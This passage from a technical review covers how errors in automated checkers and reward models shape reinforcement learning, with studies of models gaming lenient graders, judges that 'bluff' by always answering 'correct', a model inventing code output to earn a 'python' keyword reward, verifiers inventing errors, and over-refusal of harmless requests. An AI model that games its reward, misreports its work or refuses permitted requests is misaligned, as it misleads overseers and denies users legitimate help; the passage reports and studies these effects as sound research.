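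Graders that return scores can exceed the ceiling because choosing the highest score uses more information than a verdict does. Their limit then depends on how rarely wrong answers get the very highest scores. *Checking the Checkers* notes that tests with few samples cannot predict this limit. Agrawal and colleagues used scores to weight a vote, and PRISM improved best-of-N accuracy by up to 33%. Some of these comparisons used only 100 problems.

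### Training against a checker with systematic errors

Reinforcement learning changes the answers a model writes, while a search only chooses among them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects of reward errors that follow a pattern. The researchers trained two open models to add and subtract long decimals. They had an exact checker, so they could put errors into the reward on purpose and still track the true accuracy. Both models started at about 20% accuracy.

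| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
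| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false pass rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Its rule stayed the same, but the models learned to write answers that it always accepted. The checker then worked like a judge that always approves, so nearly all answers earned the same reward and learning stalled.

The two keywords led to different outcomes because they came with different ways of answering. A model that opened with "Certainly" could still do the sum properly, but one rewarded for "python" wrote code-like text and then made up the code's output.

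Egashira and colleagues measure this with a conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain a trigger. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the others in their group. They trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Phrases with a positive value led to a plateau. Among phrases with a negative value, common ones led to collapse, while rarer ones faded out and did no harm. For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers and ended with a true reward of 0.02, while "let me verify" appeared in 5.9% and ended at 0.89.

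The initial error rate did not predict the damage well. Passing answers that contained a particular phrase, which appeared in 12.8% of answers, caused fewer false passes at first than passing half of all wrong answers at random, but it did far more damage. Accepting approximate answers on only one side of the true value also did more harm than accepting them on both sides, although it covered half the range.

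With the exact checker on one step in ten, progress that would have plateaued was mostly delayed instead. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

### Are false passes worse than false alarms?

In theory, if the model cannot influence the checker's errors, wrongly rejecting right answers and wrongly approving wrong ones weaken the learning signal equally. If the checker rejects a fraction β of right answers and approves a fraction α of wrong ones, a right answer earns an average reward of 1 − β and a wrong one earns α. The learning signal scales with the difference, 1 − β − α, which is the checker's Peirce score.

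Agrawal and colleagues' own formula for a trained policy has the same symmetry:

new odds of sound over flawed step = old odds × exp((score of sound step − score of flawed step)/τ)

Here τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference copy. With scores of 0 and 1, either a false pass on the flawed step or a false alarm on the sound one reduces the gap between their scores from 1 to 0.

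Experimental results roughly agree. *Checking the Checkers* describes code-writing runs in which the checker had a Peirce's score of 0.3. They ended at 16.0 when false alarms dominated and 14.6 when false passes did, compared with 20.8 for a clean checker. False passes did more harm, but the difference is small compared with how far both results fell below the clean checker's. Among the random errors in the table above, false passes were slightly worse for Qwen and false alarms were clearly worse for OLMo.

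False passes become much worse when the model can learn to cause them, because reward then pushes it toward false passes and away from false alarms. In one extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo got past the language detector by repeating words, and both then learned the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues point out that a model cannot improve in a domain where the checker rejects every answer, because it has nothing to learn from there. Ordinary false alarms can also lower accuracy. In one mathematics study that *Checking the Checkers* covers, a rule-based checker led to a final accuracy of 51.8%, compared with 54.5% after the researchers repaired its false alarms. False passes can be nearly harmless if the model does not exploit them. In another study, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points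 but barely changed accuracy on new tasks.

### What a model learns from a lenient step grader

Step graders seem to make false passes that a model can learn to cause. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained small models with GRPO, using the product of Qwen-PRM-7B's step scores as the reward. On hard problems, that reward rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed nearly flat. High-scoring wrong answers were longer and had more steps than low-scoring ones. The trained model's answers averaged 0.51 from Qwen-PRM-7B but 0.03 from a second step grader.

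On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the original step grader solved 31.2%, compared with 71.1% for the same model trained with an answer checker. Replacing the step grader with PRISM raised the score to 42.5%, which still left most of the gap, and scores on two harder sets fell slightly. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained with the original step grader did almost as well on GSM8K as the one trained with the answer checker, scoring 92.0% against 92.3%.

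A lenient grader can still be better than a checker that gives almost no signal. When *VeriGate* trained the small model only on problems where all its answers had been wrong, the answer checker gave nearly every answer the same zero. The model solved 49.4% of GSM8K after training with the answer checker and 64.5% after training with the step grader. In ordinary training, the small model stayed at 71.0% when the step grader scored only the groups with no right answer and the answer checker scored the rest.

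## Rewards that can check only one of the two verdicts

One failing input proves that a program has a bug, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that it has none. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest program that got full marks on the official tests but was still wrong. The problem was about cows playing a game, and the program had a loop whose running time grew with the square of the number of cows sharing a strategy. Arbiter, the code judge trained in the paper, built an input in which all 200,000 cows had the same strategy, so the loop needed 40 billion steps and the program ran out of time.

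Tests used as rewards often miss wrong programs. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and a later extension has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) rewarded a small model for passing the original tests and found 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the extended ones. An audit confirmed that about 48% of them were wrong. After 400 training steps, the model did only 0.2 points worse on new problems than one trained with the extended tests. But this model only wrote programs, whereas a model that judges them can answer "correct" on every program it sees and collect the reward without that verdict being checked.

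### A sure payment against an uncertain one

Bottman and Oblomkov built a reward of this kind. Each item is a short function from MBPP with its specification. Half the functions are reference solutions, and the other half are copies with one change that makes them fail a hidden test. The model can answer "correct", or answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails. The reward for "correct" is always b. The reward for "buggy" is r if the function and the reference solution behave differently on that input, and zero otherwise. The hidden tests would have exposed every bug, but the researchers left them out of the reward, so each buggy function represents one whose bug the tests miss.

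Let p be the share of the model's "buggy" answers on buggy programs that come with a working counterexample. On a buggy program, flagging earns pr on average and "correct" earns b for certain. On a sound program, "correct" earns b and flagging earns nothing. A judge that gave the right verdict every time would therefore earn

(1 − π) × b + π × p × r

A judge that always answers "correct" would earn b. A perfect judge earns more than that only if pr/b is above 1. This comparison does not depend on the base rate π, so balancing the data does not help.

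One of the two code models, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, had p = 0.735 before reinforcement learning, and b was 0.3. With r = 0.388, flagging a buggy program earned 0.285 on average, so pr/b was 0.95. On data with equal numbers of buggy and sound programs, perfect verdicts would have earned an average of 0.293 per program, less than the 0.300 from always answering "correct". The two policies earn the same at r = 0.408. At r = 0.51, pr/b is 1.25 and perfect verdicts would earn 0.337.

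A judge that is unsure about a program should flag it if the chance of a bug is above b/(pr). That cutoff is 80% when the ratio pr/b is 1.25, 50% when it is 2, and 33% when it is 3. When the ratio is below 1, the cutoff exceeds 100%, so flagging is not worthwhile even if the judge is certain there is a bug.

Most real reward functions would at least run the available tests. If those tests miss a share m of the buggy programs, a wrong verdict of "correct" earns mb on average, and the condition relaxes to pr/b > m. This is less reassuring if the model learns which bugs the tests miss.

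### What one training step does

As in the earlier examples, updates on sound items also weaken the flags on flawed ones. In GRPO's push formula, the reward gap in favour of flagging is now pr − b on a buggy program and −c on a sound one, where c is what a wrong flag loses. Adding the pushes from both kinds of program, Bottman and Oblomkov find that a step makes the model flag more buggy programs when

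W_t × (p̃r − b) > s × W_o × c

Dividing by W_t × b gives their rule:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = (s × W_o × c) / (W_t × b)

They call the catch rate "honesty" and a "correct" verdict on a buggy program a "bluff", so the rule gives the condition under which honesty rises.

| Symbol | Meaning | Coder before training |
|---|---|---|
| h | Chance that the model flags a given program | varies |
| W_t | Sum of h(1 − h) over buggy programs | W_o/W_t = 1.04 |
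| W_o | The same sum over sound programs | |
| p̃ | Success rate of counterexamples, weighted by h(1 − h) | 0.67 |
| c | Reward lost by flagging a sound program | 0.3, the same as b |
| s | Effect of an update on a sound program on the verdict for buggy ones, relative to that of an update on another buggy program | 0.89 |
| κ | Pull of the sound programs toward "correct" | 0.92 |

Because of the weighting by h(1 − h), programs on which the model is undecided count most. For the coder, p̃r/b must exceed 1.92 at the start, which requires r above about 0.86 (a plain pr/b of about 2.1). At r = 0.51, p̃r/b is 1.14, so the rule predicts that the coder will at first flag fewer buggy programs, even though flagging them earns more reward than passing them. Once the model is sure about the sound programs, W_o and κ shrink and the threshold falls toward 1.

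Like the push formula, the rule leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. For one of their other models, Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that including this division would move the threshold to r = b, but they did not train with it.

### Too little pay and too much

The second code model was Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with p = 0.708. The table shows both models' verdicts after 100 training steps (200 for Phi at a ratio of 1.25).

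| pr/b | Coder: buggy flagged | Coder: sound passed | Coder: Peirce's score | Phi: buggy flagged | Phi: sound passed | Phi: Peirce's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 0.46 | 65% | 74% | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 3% | 100% | 0.03 |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 0.36 | 49% | 94% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 0.53 | 66% | 78% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 0.38 | 87% | 52% | 0.39 |

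At a ratio of 0.95, the coder flagged nothing after 20 steps and never recovered. At 1.25, its flagging rate also fell to zero by step 30, but by step 80 it was flagging 32% of buggy programs.

At a ratio of 3, both models flagged nearly all the buggy programs but called only 45% and 52% of the sound ones correct. Bottman and Oblomkov had predicted a ceiling of about 2.2 from measurements made before training. Above that ratio, buggy programs push the model toward "buggy" more strongly than sound programs push it toward "correct". The coder could have received about the same reward with fewer flags. By the published rates, the coder trained at a ratio of 3 received about 0.51 per program, while the coder trained at 2 would have received about 0.52 under the same reward scheme. Each code run used a single random seed, so small differences between runs mean little.

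In another run, the researchers removed the sound programs from the coder's training data and kept the ratio at 1.25. The early dip disappeared, and the coder flagged 92% of buggy programs at step 10. By step 30 it also flagged every sound program. Training on sound programs had suppressed flagging, but it was also the only thing that kept the coder from flagging everything.

### The lottery control

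Most of the runs used logic puzzles written in Datalog, a simple rule language. Each puzzle gives facts, rules for deriving new facts, and a goal. A proof supports the answer "derivable", and a complete list of everything that follows from the facts supports "underivable". A program can check both, but Bottman and Oblomkov gave "derivable" a reward of b = 0.6 even without a valid proof, so that it would correspond to "correct" in the code task. A valid proof received 1 and a valid list received r. Their 3-billion-parameter model started with p = 0.77 on puzzles with proofs two levels deep and p = 0.66 on puzzles with proofs three levels deep.

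No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, defined as a catch rate of 20% or less. This held for the puzzles, the two code models and a separate test that rewarded "I don't know". Below 1, the two-level model collapsed at ratios of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. But one of two runs avoided collapse at 0.93, and all four did at 0.95, ending with catch rates of 68–85%.

These surviving runs had become better at writing valid lists. In the four runs at 0.95, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. To test whether this improvement explained their survival, the researchers replaced the checker with a random reward of r, given with probability equal to the starting p. The average reward was the same at the start, but writing better lists no longer increased it.

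In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, all the lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. The checked models could also have raised p by attempting only easy puzzles, but this accounted for about 1 point of the 12-point rise in the runs at 0.95.

Below the threshold, then, the outcome depends on whether the model improves before it stops flagging cases. A simulation based on this idea put the chance of reaching a 60% catch rate at 4–13% for each three-level run at a ratio of 0.92. Bottman and Oblomkov recorded this forecast before the three runs finished, and none of the runs reached 60%.

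### Paying generously, then cutting

If improvement saves a run, a developer can give the model time to improve. Bottman and Oblomkov propose starting with pr/b well above 1, keeping the checker on, and lowering the reward r once the model's current success rate would keep the ratio above 1 at the new value.

On the two-level puzzles, they trained one model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the reward to a level that had given the starting model a ratio of 0.95. The model's catch rate stayed between 89% and 99% for the next 100 steps. For models trained at the lower reward from the start, the catch rate fell to between 6% and 48% before it recovered.

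On the three-level puzzles, the first phase rewarded only valid proofs and lists and raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. The reward that had given the starting model a ratio of 0.92 gave the improved model a ratio of 1.07. Three runs from the improved model never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%, while three runs from the starting model fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. The first phase added 200 training steps, so longer training may explain part of the advantage.

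They did not try the schedule on code, where a developer who can choose r could keep the ratio near 2, where both models did best. The schedule is more useful when something else fixes the final reward at a low level. It also needs a model that already produces some valid counterexamples, because when p is near zero, no reasonable r makes flagging worthwhile.

### Unit tests that always expect a bug

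In program repair, the usual reward is 1 if the repaired program passes its unit tests and 0 otherwise. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen models with this reward on 5,274 programs, each with a bug in a single line. Every training program needed a change, so it was always right to look for something to change. The paper then gave the models 1,512 correct programs to fix. The table shows how many the models returned unchanged, first with a prompt that implied there was a bug and then with one that told them to return correct code as it was.

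| Model size and prompt | Before training | Unit-test reward | PreciseCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, bug implied | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| 9 billion, bug implied | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| 27 billion, bug implied | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |
| 4 billion, no change allowed for | 68.3% | 51.4% | 71.9% |
| 9 billion, no change allowed for | 71.0% | 51.5% | 73.7% |
| 27 billion, no change allowed for | 75.5% | 67.9% | 80.4% |

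The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than the training. But unit-test training did more harm with the fairer prompt (8 to 20 points) than with the one that implied a bug (4 to 11 points), so the models had not merely become better at obeying that implication.

Zhan and colleagues describe the models as hallucinating bugs, which is plausible, though an unnecessary edit can also be a harmless rewrite. With the first prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model broke 17.8% of the correct programs after unit-test training, down slightly from 19.3% before.

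PreciseCoder, their alternative, keeps the unit tests and adds a score for the edit:

reward = 2/3 × (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) + 1/3 × F1

This F1 is the harmonic mean of edit precision, the share of changed lines that the repair needed, and edit recall, the share of bugs that the edit fixed. To measure them, the researchers put each of the model's changes into an otherwise repaired program and rerun the tests. They count recall as 1 whenever the whole program passes. A passing repair that changes five lines where one was enough has a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33, so its reward is 0.78, compared with 1 for the one-line repair. During training, they normalise the edit score and the test result separately within each group so that the edit score does not dominate.

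The smallest model's average edit shrank from 13.8 lines under the unit-test reward to 3.0, while its pass rate stayed at about 55%. It also left more correct programs unchanged, although its training included none. Training a model to change only the lines that need it apparently also makes it less likely to edit programs that need no changes.

Adding sound programs to the training data worked even better on this measure. With 1,055 sound programs added and a reward for small edits to them, the two smaller models returned 74% and 72% of the sound test programs unchanged under the first prompt. But the pass rate on buggy programs fell from 55.1% to 50.6% for the smallest model and from 63.9% to 61.3% for the next smallest.

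### True statements called false

A judge can still favor one verdict when it is trained on equal numbers of flawed and sound items and the reward checks both verdicts. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) wanted to stop a model from "proving" false theorems whenever a user asked. They took 3,026 statements from mathematics papers, made a false version of each, and trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with GRPO. The reward was 1 for the right label, "True" or "False", and 0 otherwise. They tested the model on 200 true and 200 false statements.

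| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False statements called false | 38.0% | 79.0% |
| True statements called false | 38.5% | 51.5% |
| No readable verdict | 38.0% | 0.25% |
| Peirce's score | −0.005 | 0.275 |

After training, the model rejected more true statements, 51.5% instead of 38.5%, mainly because it answered more often. It also accepted more of them, 48.5% instead of 21%. Before training, it often ran out of space before it reached an answer. The published rates imply that it gave a verdict on 119 of the 200 true statements and called 77 of those false, or 65%. After training, that share fell to about 52%. Bottman and Oblomkov liken the rise in rejections to the behaviour of their code models at high payoffs, but the missing verdicts make this a poor comparison.

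The trained model still leans toward "False" despite equal rewards on matched pairs. On 59% of the pairs, it failed to give the two versions different verdicts. Cheng and colleagues calculate that if 1% of the statements in a collection were wrong, only about 1.5% of the model's flags would be right. They also discount their most impressive result, a rise from 40% to 87% on the part of BrokenArXiv that asks for a disproof, because every statement there is false.

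### Right verdicts with invented reasons

Even a reward that checks both verdicts can leave the reasons unchecked. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and then gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs on the same scale. The first version of the reward was

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

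R_format is 1 if the answer contains both an evaluation and a score. A verifier that always gave 0.5 would always earn at least half the reward, and it would average 0.67 if the three scores were equally common. The researchers were more concerned that a verifier could give a flawed proof the right low score, invent an error to explain it, and earn the full reward.

To prevent this, they had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those grades. It judges whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score. Its own grade becomes a third factor:

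R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

A verifier that invents an error and receives an R_meta of 0 now gets no reward, even if its score is right. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Measuring only accuracy would therefore have missed the improvement. But the meta-verifier graded the analyses, and the verifier had learned to maximise the meta-verifier's grades, so an outside panel might find a smaller gain.

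Shao and colleagues applied the same idea to a model that writes proofs and assesses them. Without special training, that model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward gave the proof a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment 0.24:

R = R_format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

A worthless proof receives no reward if the model rates it perfect and up to 0.24 if the model reports and explains the failure. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. Reporting a failure honestly therefore raises the reward, but a correct proof earns much more, so there is little incentive to fail on purpose.

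A proof is still judged correct by default. In the later training rounds, the researchers labelled new proofs automatically and gave the top score to any proof in which repeated analyses had found no genuine problem. In their most intensive search for contest solutions, they stopped once a proof had passed 64 separate checks. A flaw that each check has a 5% chance of detecting would survive 64 independent checks about 4% of the time, and a flaw that the verifier never detects would survive any number of checks.

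Reasons are easier to check in code, because a judge can run a counterexample. Deng and colleagues first rewarded their judge only for its verdict, on training data in which 85% of the programs were flawed. The reward rose, but accuracy on a separate validation set stayed at 56–58%. The judge also almost stopped testing the programs, and its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below 1.

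In the final version, a correct rejection without evidence earns 0.05. Code that runs and produces an input adds 0.05, a legal input adds 0.10, an input that breaks the program adds 0.75, and naming the type of failure adds the last 0.05. Rejecting everything without evidence would now earn an average of about 0.04 per program instead of 0.85. Training with this reward raised the share of flawed programs the judge could break, from 41% to 63%. Its verdict accuracy rose from 71% to 87% on a test where rejecting everything would score about 67%.

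The counterexamples were also a reasonable check on the written explanations. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of the judge's diagnoses and found 83% correct. When a diagnosis came with a counterexample, the counterexample broke the program 72% of the time if the diagnosis was correct and 10% of the time if it was wrong or empty.

A correct "Accepted" still earns the full reward without evidence, since there is none to give. Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 for each flawed program the judge accepted. On the harder problems, the share of acceptances that were right rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of sound programs the judge accepted fell from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

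## Refusing and abstaining

A chatbot deciding whether to refuse a request makes the same kind of judgment as a monitor deciding whether to raise an alarm. A harmful request corresponds to a flawed item, so refusing it is a catch and answering it is a false pass. Refusing a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal, is a false alarm. The constant policies are to comply with everything and to refuse everything.

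Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. The table shows the share of correct decisions for different mixes of harmful and harmless requests.

| Harmful prompts in the mix | This model | Always comply | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 1% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 94.5% | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% | 0% | 100% |

The model beats both constant policies only when between about 9.5% and 94.7% of the prompts are harmful. Ordinary traffic probably falls below that range, and a test made only of harmful prompts lies above it.

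Safety tests made up only of harmful prompts are common. *DataRx* (2026) uses three of them to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer. A model that refused everything would get 0%, the best possible score. The paper also measures accuracy on tasks such as mathematics and translation. Those results would reveal a model that refused everything, but not one that refused every question containing the word "kill".

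RefusalBench, a test described in the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), is imbalanced in the opposite direction. Its 166 prompts come from 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. Answering earns credit in 29 categories, and refusing earns credit in the other three, which include suicide and human trafficking. If the categories were equally large, always complying would score about 91 and always refusing about 9. GPT-5 scored 11.3, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 15.4 and Grok 4 scored 51.3. GPT-5's score is close to that of always refusing, but the test deliberately uses requests that leading models refuse, so we can infer little from it about how they handle ordinary requests. Whether a model should answer prompts in the 29 categories is also a policy choice.

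### Tests that pair the two sides

A model that always complies gets a perfect score on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so a benchmark needs harmful prompts as well. XSTest combines 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to "shoot a photo", with 200 similar prompts that are harmful. OR-Bench uses language models to produce harmless look-alikes in bulk. The models write harmful prompts, rewrite them as harmless ones that still sound toxic, and keep those that a model is likely to refuse. A harder subset, which *FalseReject* (2025) uses to measure over-refusal, contains prompts selected by how often models reject them.

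*RewardBench* (2024) applies the same idea to reward models, which have to score the better of two responses higher. The refusal counts as better in 354 pairs (100 about dangerous requests, 100 about offensive ones and 154 from XSTest's harmful side), and the answer counts as better in 250 pairs from XSTest's harmless side. A reward model that always preferred the refusal would be right on 59% of the 604 pairs, and one that always preferred the answer would be right on 41%. *RM-Bench* (2024) also tests both sides, and removes refusals from the responses that count as better on harmless prompts.

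Scoring harmless and dangerous requests separately shows whether a judge favors answering or refusing. In *CARMO* (2024), four language models acting as judges chose correctly on 95–98% of RewardBench's harmless XSTest pairs, but on only 74–81% of the pairs about dangerous requests. When they erred on the dangerous requests, they preferred an answer that people had checked and found harmful.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 open models. The table shows results for five of them on OR-Bench. Peirce's score is one minus the sum of the two error rates. Any safe response to a harmful prompt counts as a catch, even if the model didn't refuse.

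| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer | Peirce's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.99 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.70 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 0.48 |

Across the 21 models, the correlation between the over-refusal rate and the unsafe-answer rate was −0.03. If the models differed only in how readily they refused, those with more over-refusal would give fewer unsafe answers. Airavata is worse than Qwen on both, so more refusal does not guarantee more safety. With only 21 models, though, a moderate correlation in either direction is possible. The choice of judge also matters, because two judge models largely agreed on over-refusal but differed substantially on which answers were harmful.

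Some papers merge the two rates into one score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses F1, with harmful requests as the positive class. A policy that always refuses still gets a high F1 when harmful prompts are common, so the separate rates are worth reporting too.

### How refusal enters a reward model

A reward model trained on preference pairs does no better than chance if it gives every response the same score, but it can still learn to score refusals above answers regardless of the prompt.

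Take only the pairs that contain one refusal and one answer, and let ρ be the share in which the refusal is preferred. The usual loss is the one PRISM uses, −log σ(score of preferred response − score of rejected response). If the reward model cannot tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, the best it can do is give refusals a fixed bonus b. Its average loss is then

−ρ × log σ(b) − (1 − ρ) × log σ(−b)

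This is lowest when σ(b) = ρ, which gives

b = log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

The bonus for refusing is zero when the refusal is preferred in half the pairs (ρ = 50%), 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. If the refusal is preferred in every pair, the loss keeps falling as the bonus grows. A chatbot trained on these scores would be rewarded for refusing any request.

Adding ordinary requests for recipes or code does not solve this, because the reward model can learn to give the bonus only on prompts that mention weapons or drugs. The size of the bonus then depends on ρ among those prompts. To reduce it, the data must include harmless prompts on the same subjects, with the answer preferred to the refusal.

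The bias is not inevitable. In the preference data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), about 72–73% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were refusals. When those shares are equal, refusals are preferred to answers as often as the reverse, so ρ is 50% and the overall bonus is zero. Refusals could still earn a bonus on some subjects if penalties on others offset it.

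A reward model that gives each response a single score can fail simply because its training data covers too few kinds of prompt. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained such a model to predict harmfulness, using conversations in which hired workers had tried to provoke harmful replies. The model rated replies to ordinary instructions as harmful because its training data contained only hostile questions. Adding 2,000 examples of helpful conversations with a harm score of zero corrected this. The researchers used the model only to evaluate responses, but if they had used the first version as a training reward, it would have discouraged ordinary help.

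### How much refusal data is too much

Bianchi and colleagues also varied the amount of refusal data, fine-tuning small open models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful ones, most of them paired with refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 of these examples was enough to make the models substantially less harmful. With 2,000, Llama 7B gave over-cautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Its scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

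The harmful instructions made up only 9% of that training set, so overall class imbalance cannot explain the over-refusal. But nearly all the prompts that sounded dangerous were probably harmful, so a model that refused all of them would have fitted the data well. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the over-refusal came from a shortage of examples like those in XSTest.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this explanation. It extracts the features that trigger refusals from harmful training prompts and creates 248 harmless prompts that share them. Fine-tuning on these prompts balanced safety and helpfulness better than fine-tuning on about 22,000 general instructions, which led to strong over-refusal. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, over-refusal also clustered around certain subjects. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in a test about social groups, but 16.3%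 of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish.

The quality of the safety data can matter more than its share of the training data. *DataRx* mixed one safety example into every 100 ordinary training examples. Random examples from the Aegis dataset lowered Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate from 20.2% to 7.5%, but random examples from BeaverTails raised it to 59.2%, probably because BeaverTails contains many poor examples.

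Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison using reinforcement learning in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 prompts, with the share of harmful prompts set at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The model received a reward of up to 1 for a harmless response to a harmful prompt, and between 0 and 1 for a helpful response to a harmless prompt.

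Let λ be the share of harmful prompts, a the average reward for answering a harmless prompt, and u the reward for refusing it. Always refusing earns λ + (1 − λ) × u. A model that refuses only the harmful prompts earns λ + (1 − λ) × a. The advantage of telling them apart is therefore

(1 − λ) × (a − u)

This falls by a factor of nine as λ rises from 10% to 90%, and reaches zero when every prompt is harmful.

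The results followed the same pattern. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer but also made it refuse more harmless prompts. When all the prompts were harmful, the reward quickly levelled off, the responses became much shorter, and the model refused harmless requests too. When 90% were harmful, telling the prompts apart still earned more reward than refusing everything, so the extra refusals probably occurred because the model had difficulty learning to tell them apart.

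Including look-alikes from OR-Bench among the harmless prompts also made the model refuse less on XSTest without making it less safe. Developers still mix in harmless prompts as a precaution. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) does so "to prevent collapse into strict refusals".

Kim and colleagues also tried supervised training on the same five mixtures, and the harmful share made little difference. This seems to conflict with Bianchi and colleagues' results, but they trained on short, mostly stock refusals, while Kim and colleagues used long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. A stock refusal fits every harmful prompt equally well, so a model can learn to give it without learning what made the prompt harmful.

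Two other experiments support the same conclusion. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements with training only on explanations of why a request is harmful. Training on explanations led to fewer false refusals at every dataset size tested, from 256 to 2,048 examples. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) raised the share of safety examples that included such explanations from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. As the share rose, Llama-2-7B made steadily fewer false refusals without becoming less safe.

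### What "I don't know" should earn

A model can also abstain because it doesn't know the answer. The constant policies are then to always answer or to always abstain. Training for one kind of declining can affect the other. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models that learned safety refusals first and "I don't know" second lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly, but models trained in the reverse order did not.

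Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy even at 1% confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They argue that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

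Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p − c × (1 − p) on average, so the break-even confidence is c/(1 + c), as in Chow's rule. This threshold is 0% at c = 0, 50% at c = 1, 75% at c = 3 and 90% at c = 9. A model whose confidence never reaches the threshold gets the highest expected score by always abstaining.

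A weak model might have an 80% chance of being right on a fifth of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. The table shows its average reward per question if it always answers, answers only the easier fifth, or always abstains.

| Points lost for a wrong answer (c) | Always answer | Answer the easier fifth | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.52 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.80 | 0 | 0 |
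| 9 | −6.60 | −0.20 | 0 |

Answering selectively is best only when the penalty c is between about 0.11 and 4. With a penalty of 9, this model does best by always abstaining, though the same penalty would suit a model whose confidence is often 95%.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. The best policy at every threshold is then to answer only when confidence exceeds t. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while many others reward guessing. A test that counts only errors would not help either, since a model that always abstains makes none. The earlier experiment by He and colleagues showed that training with a stated threshold also requires an algorithm that doesn't cancel the penalty.

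### Training with three rewards

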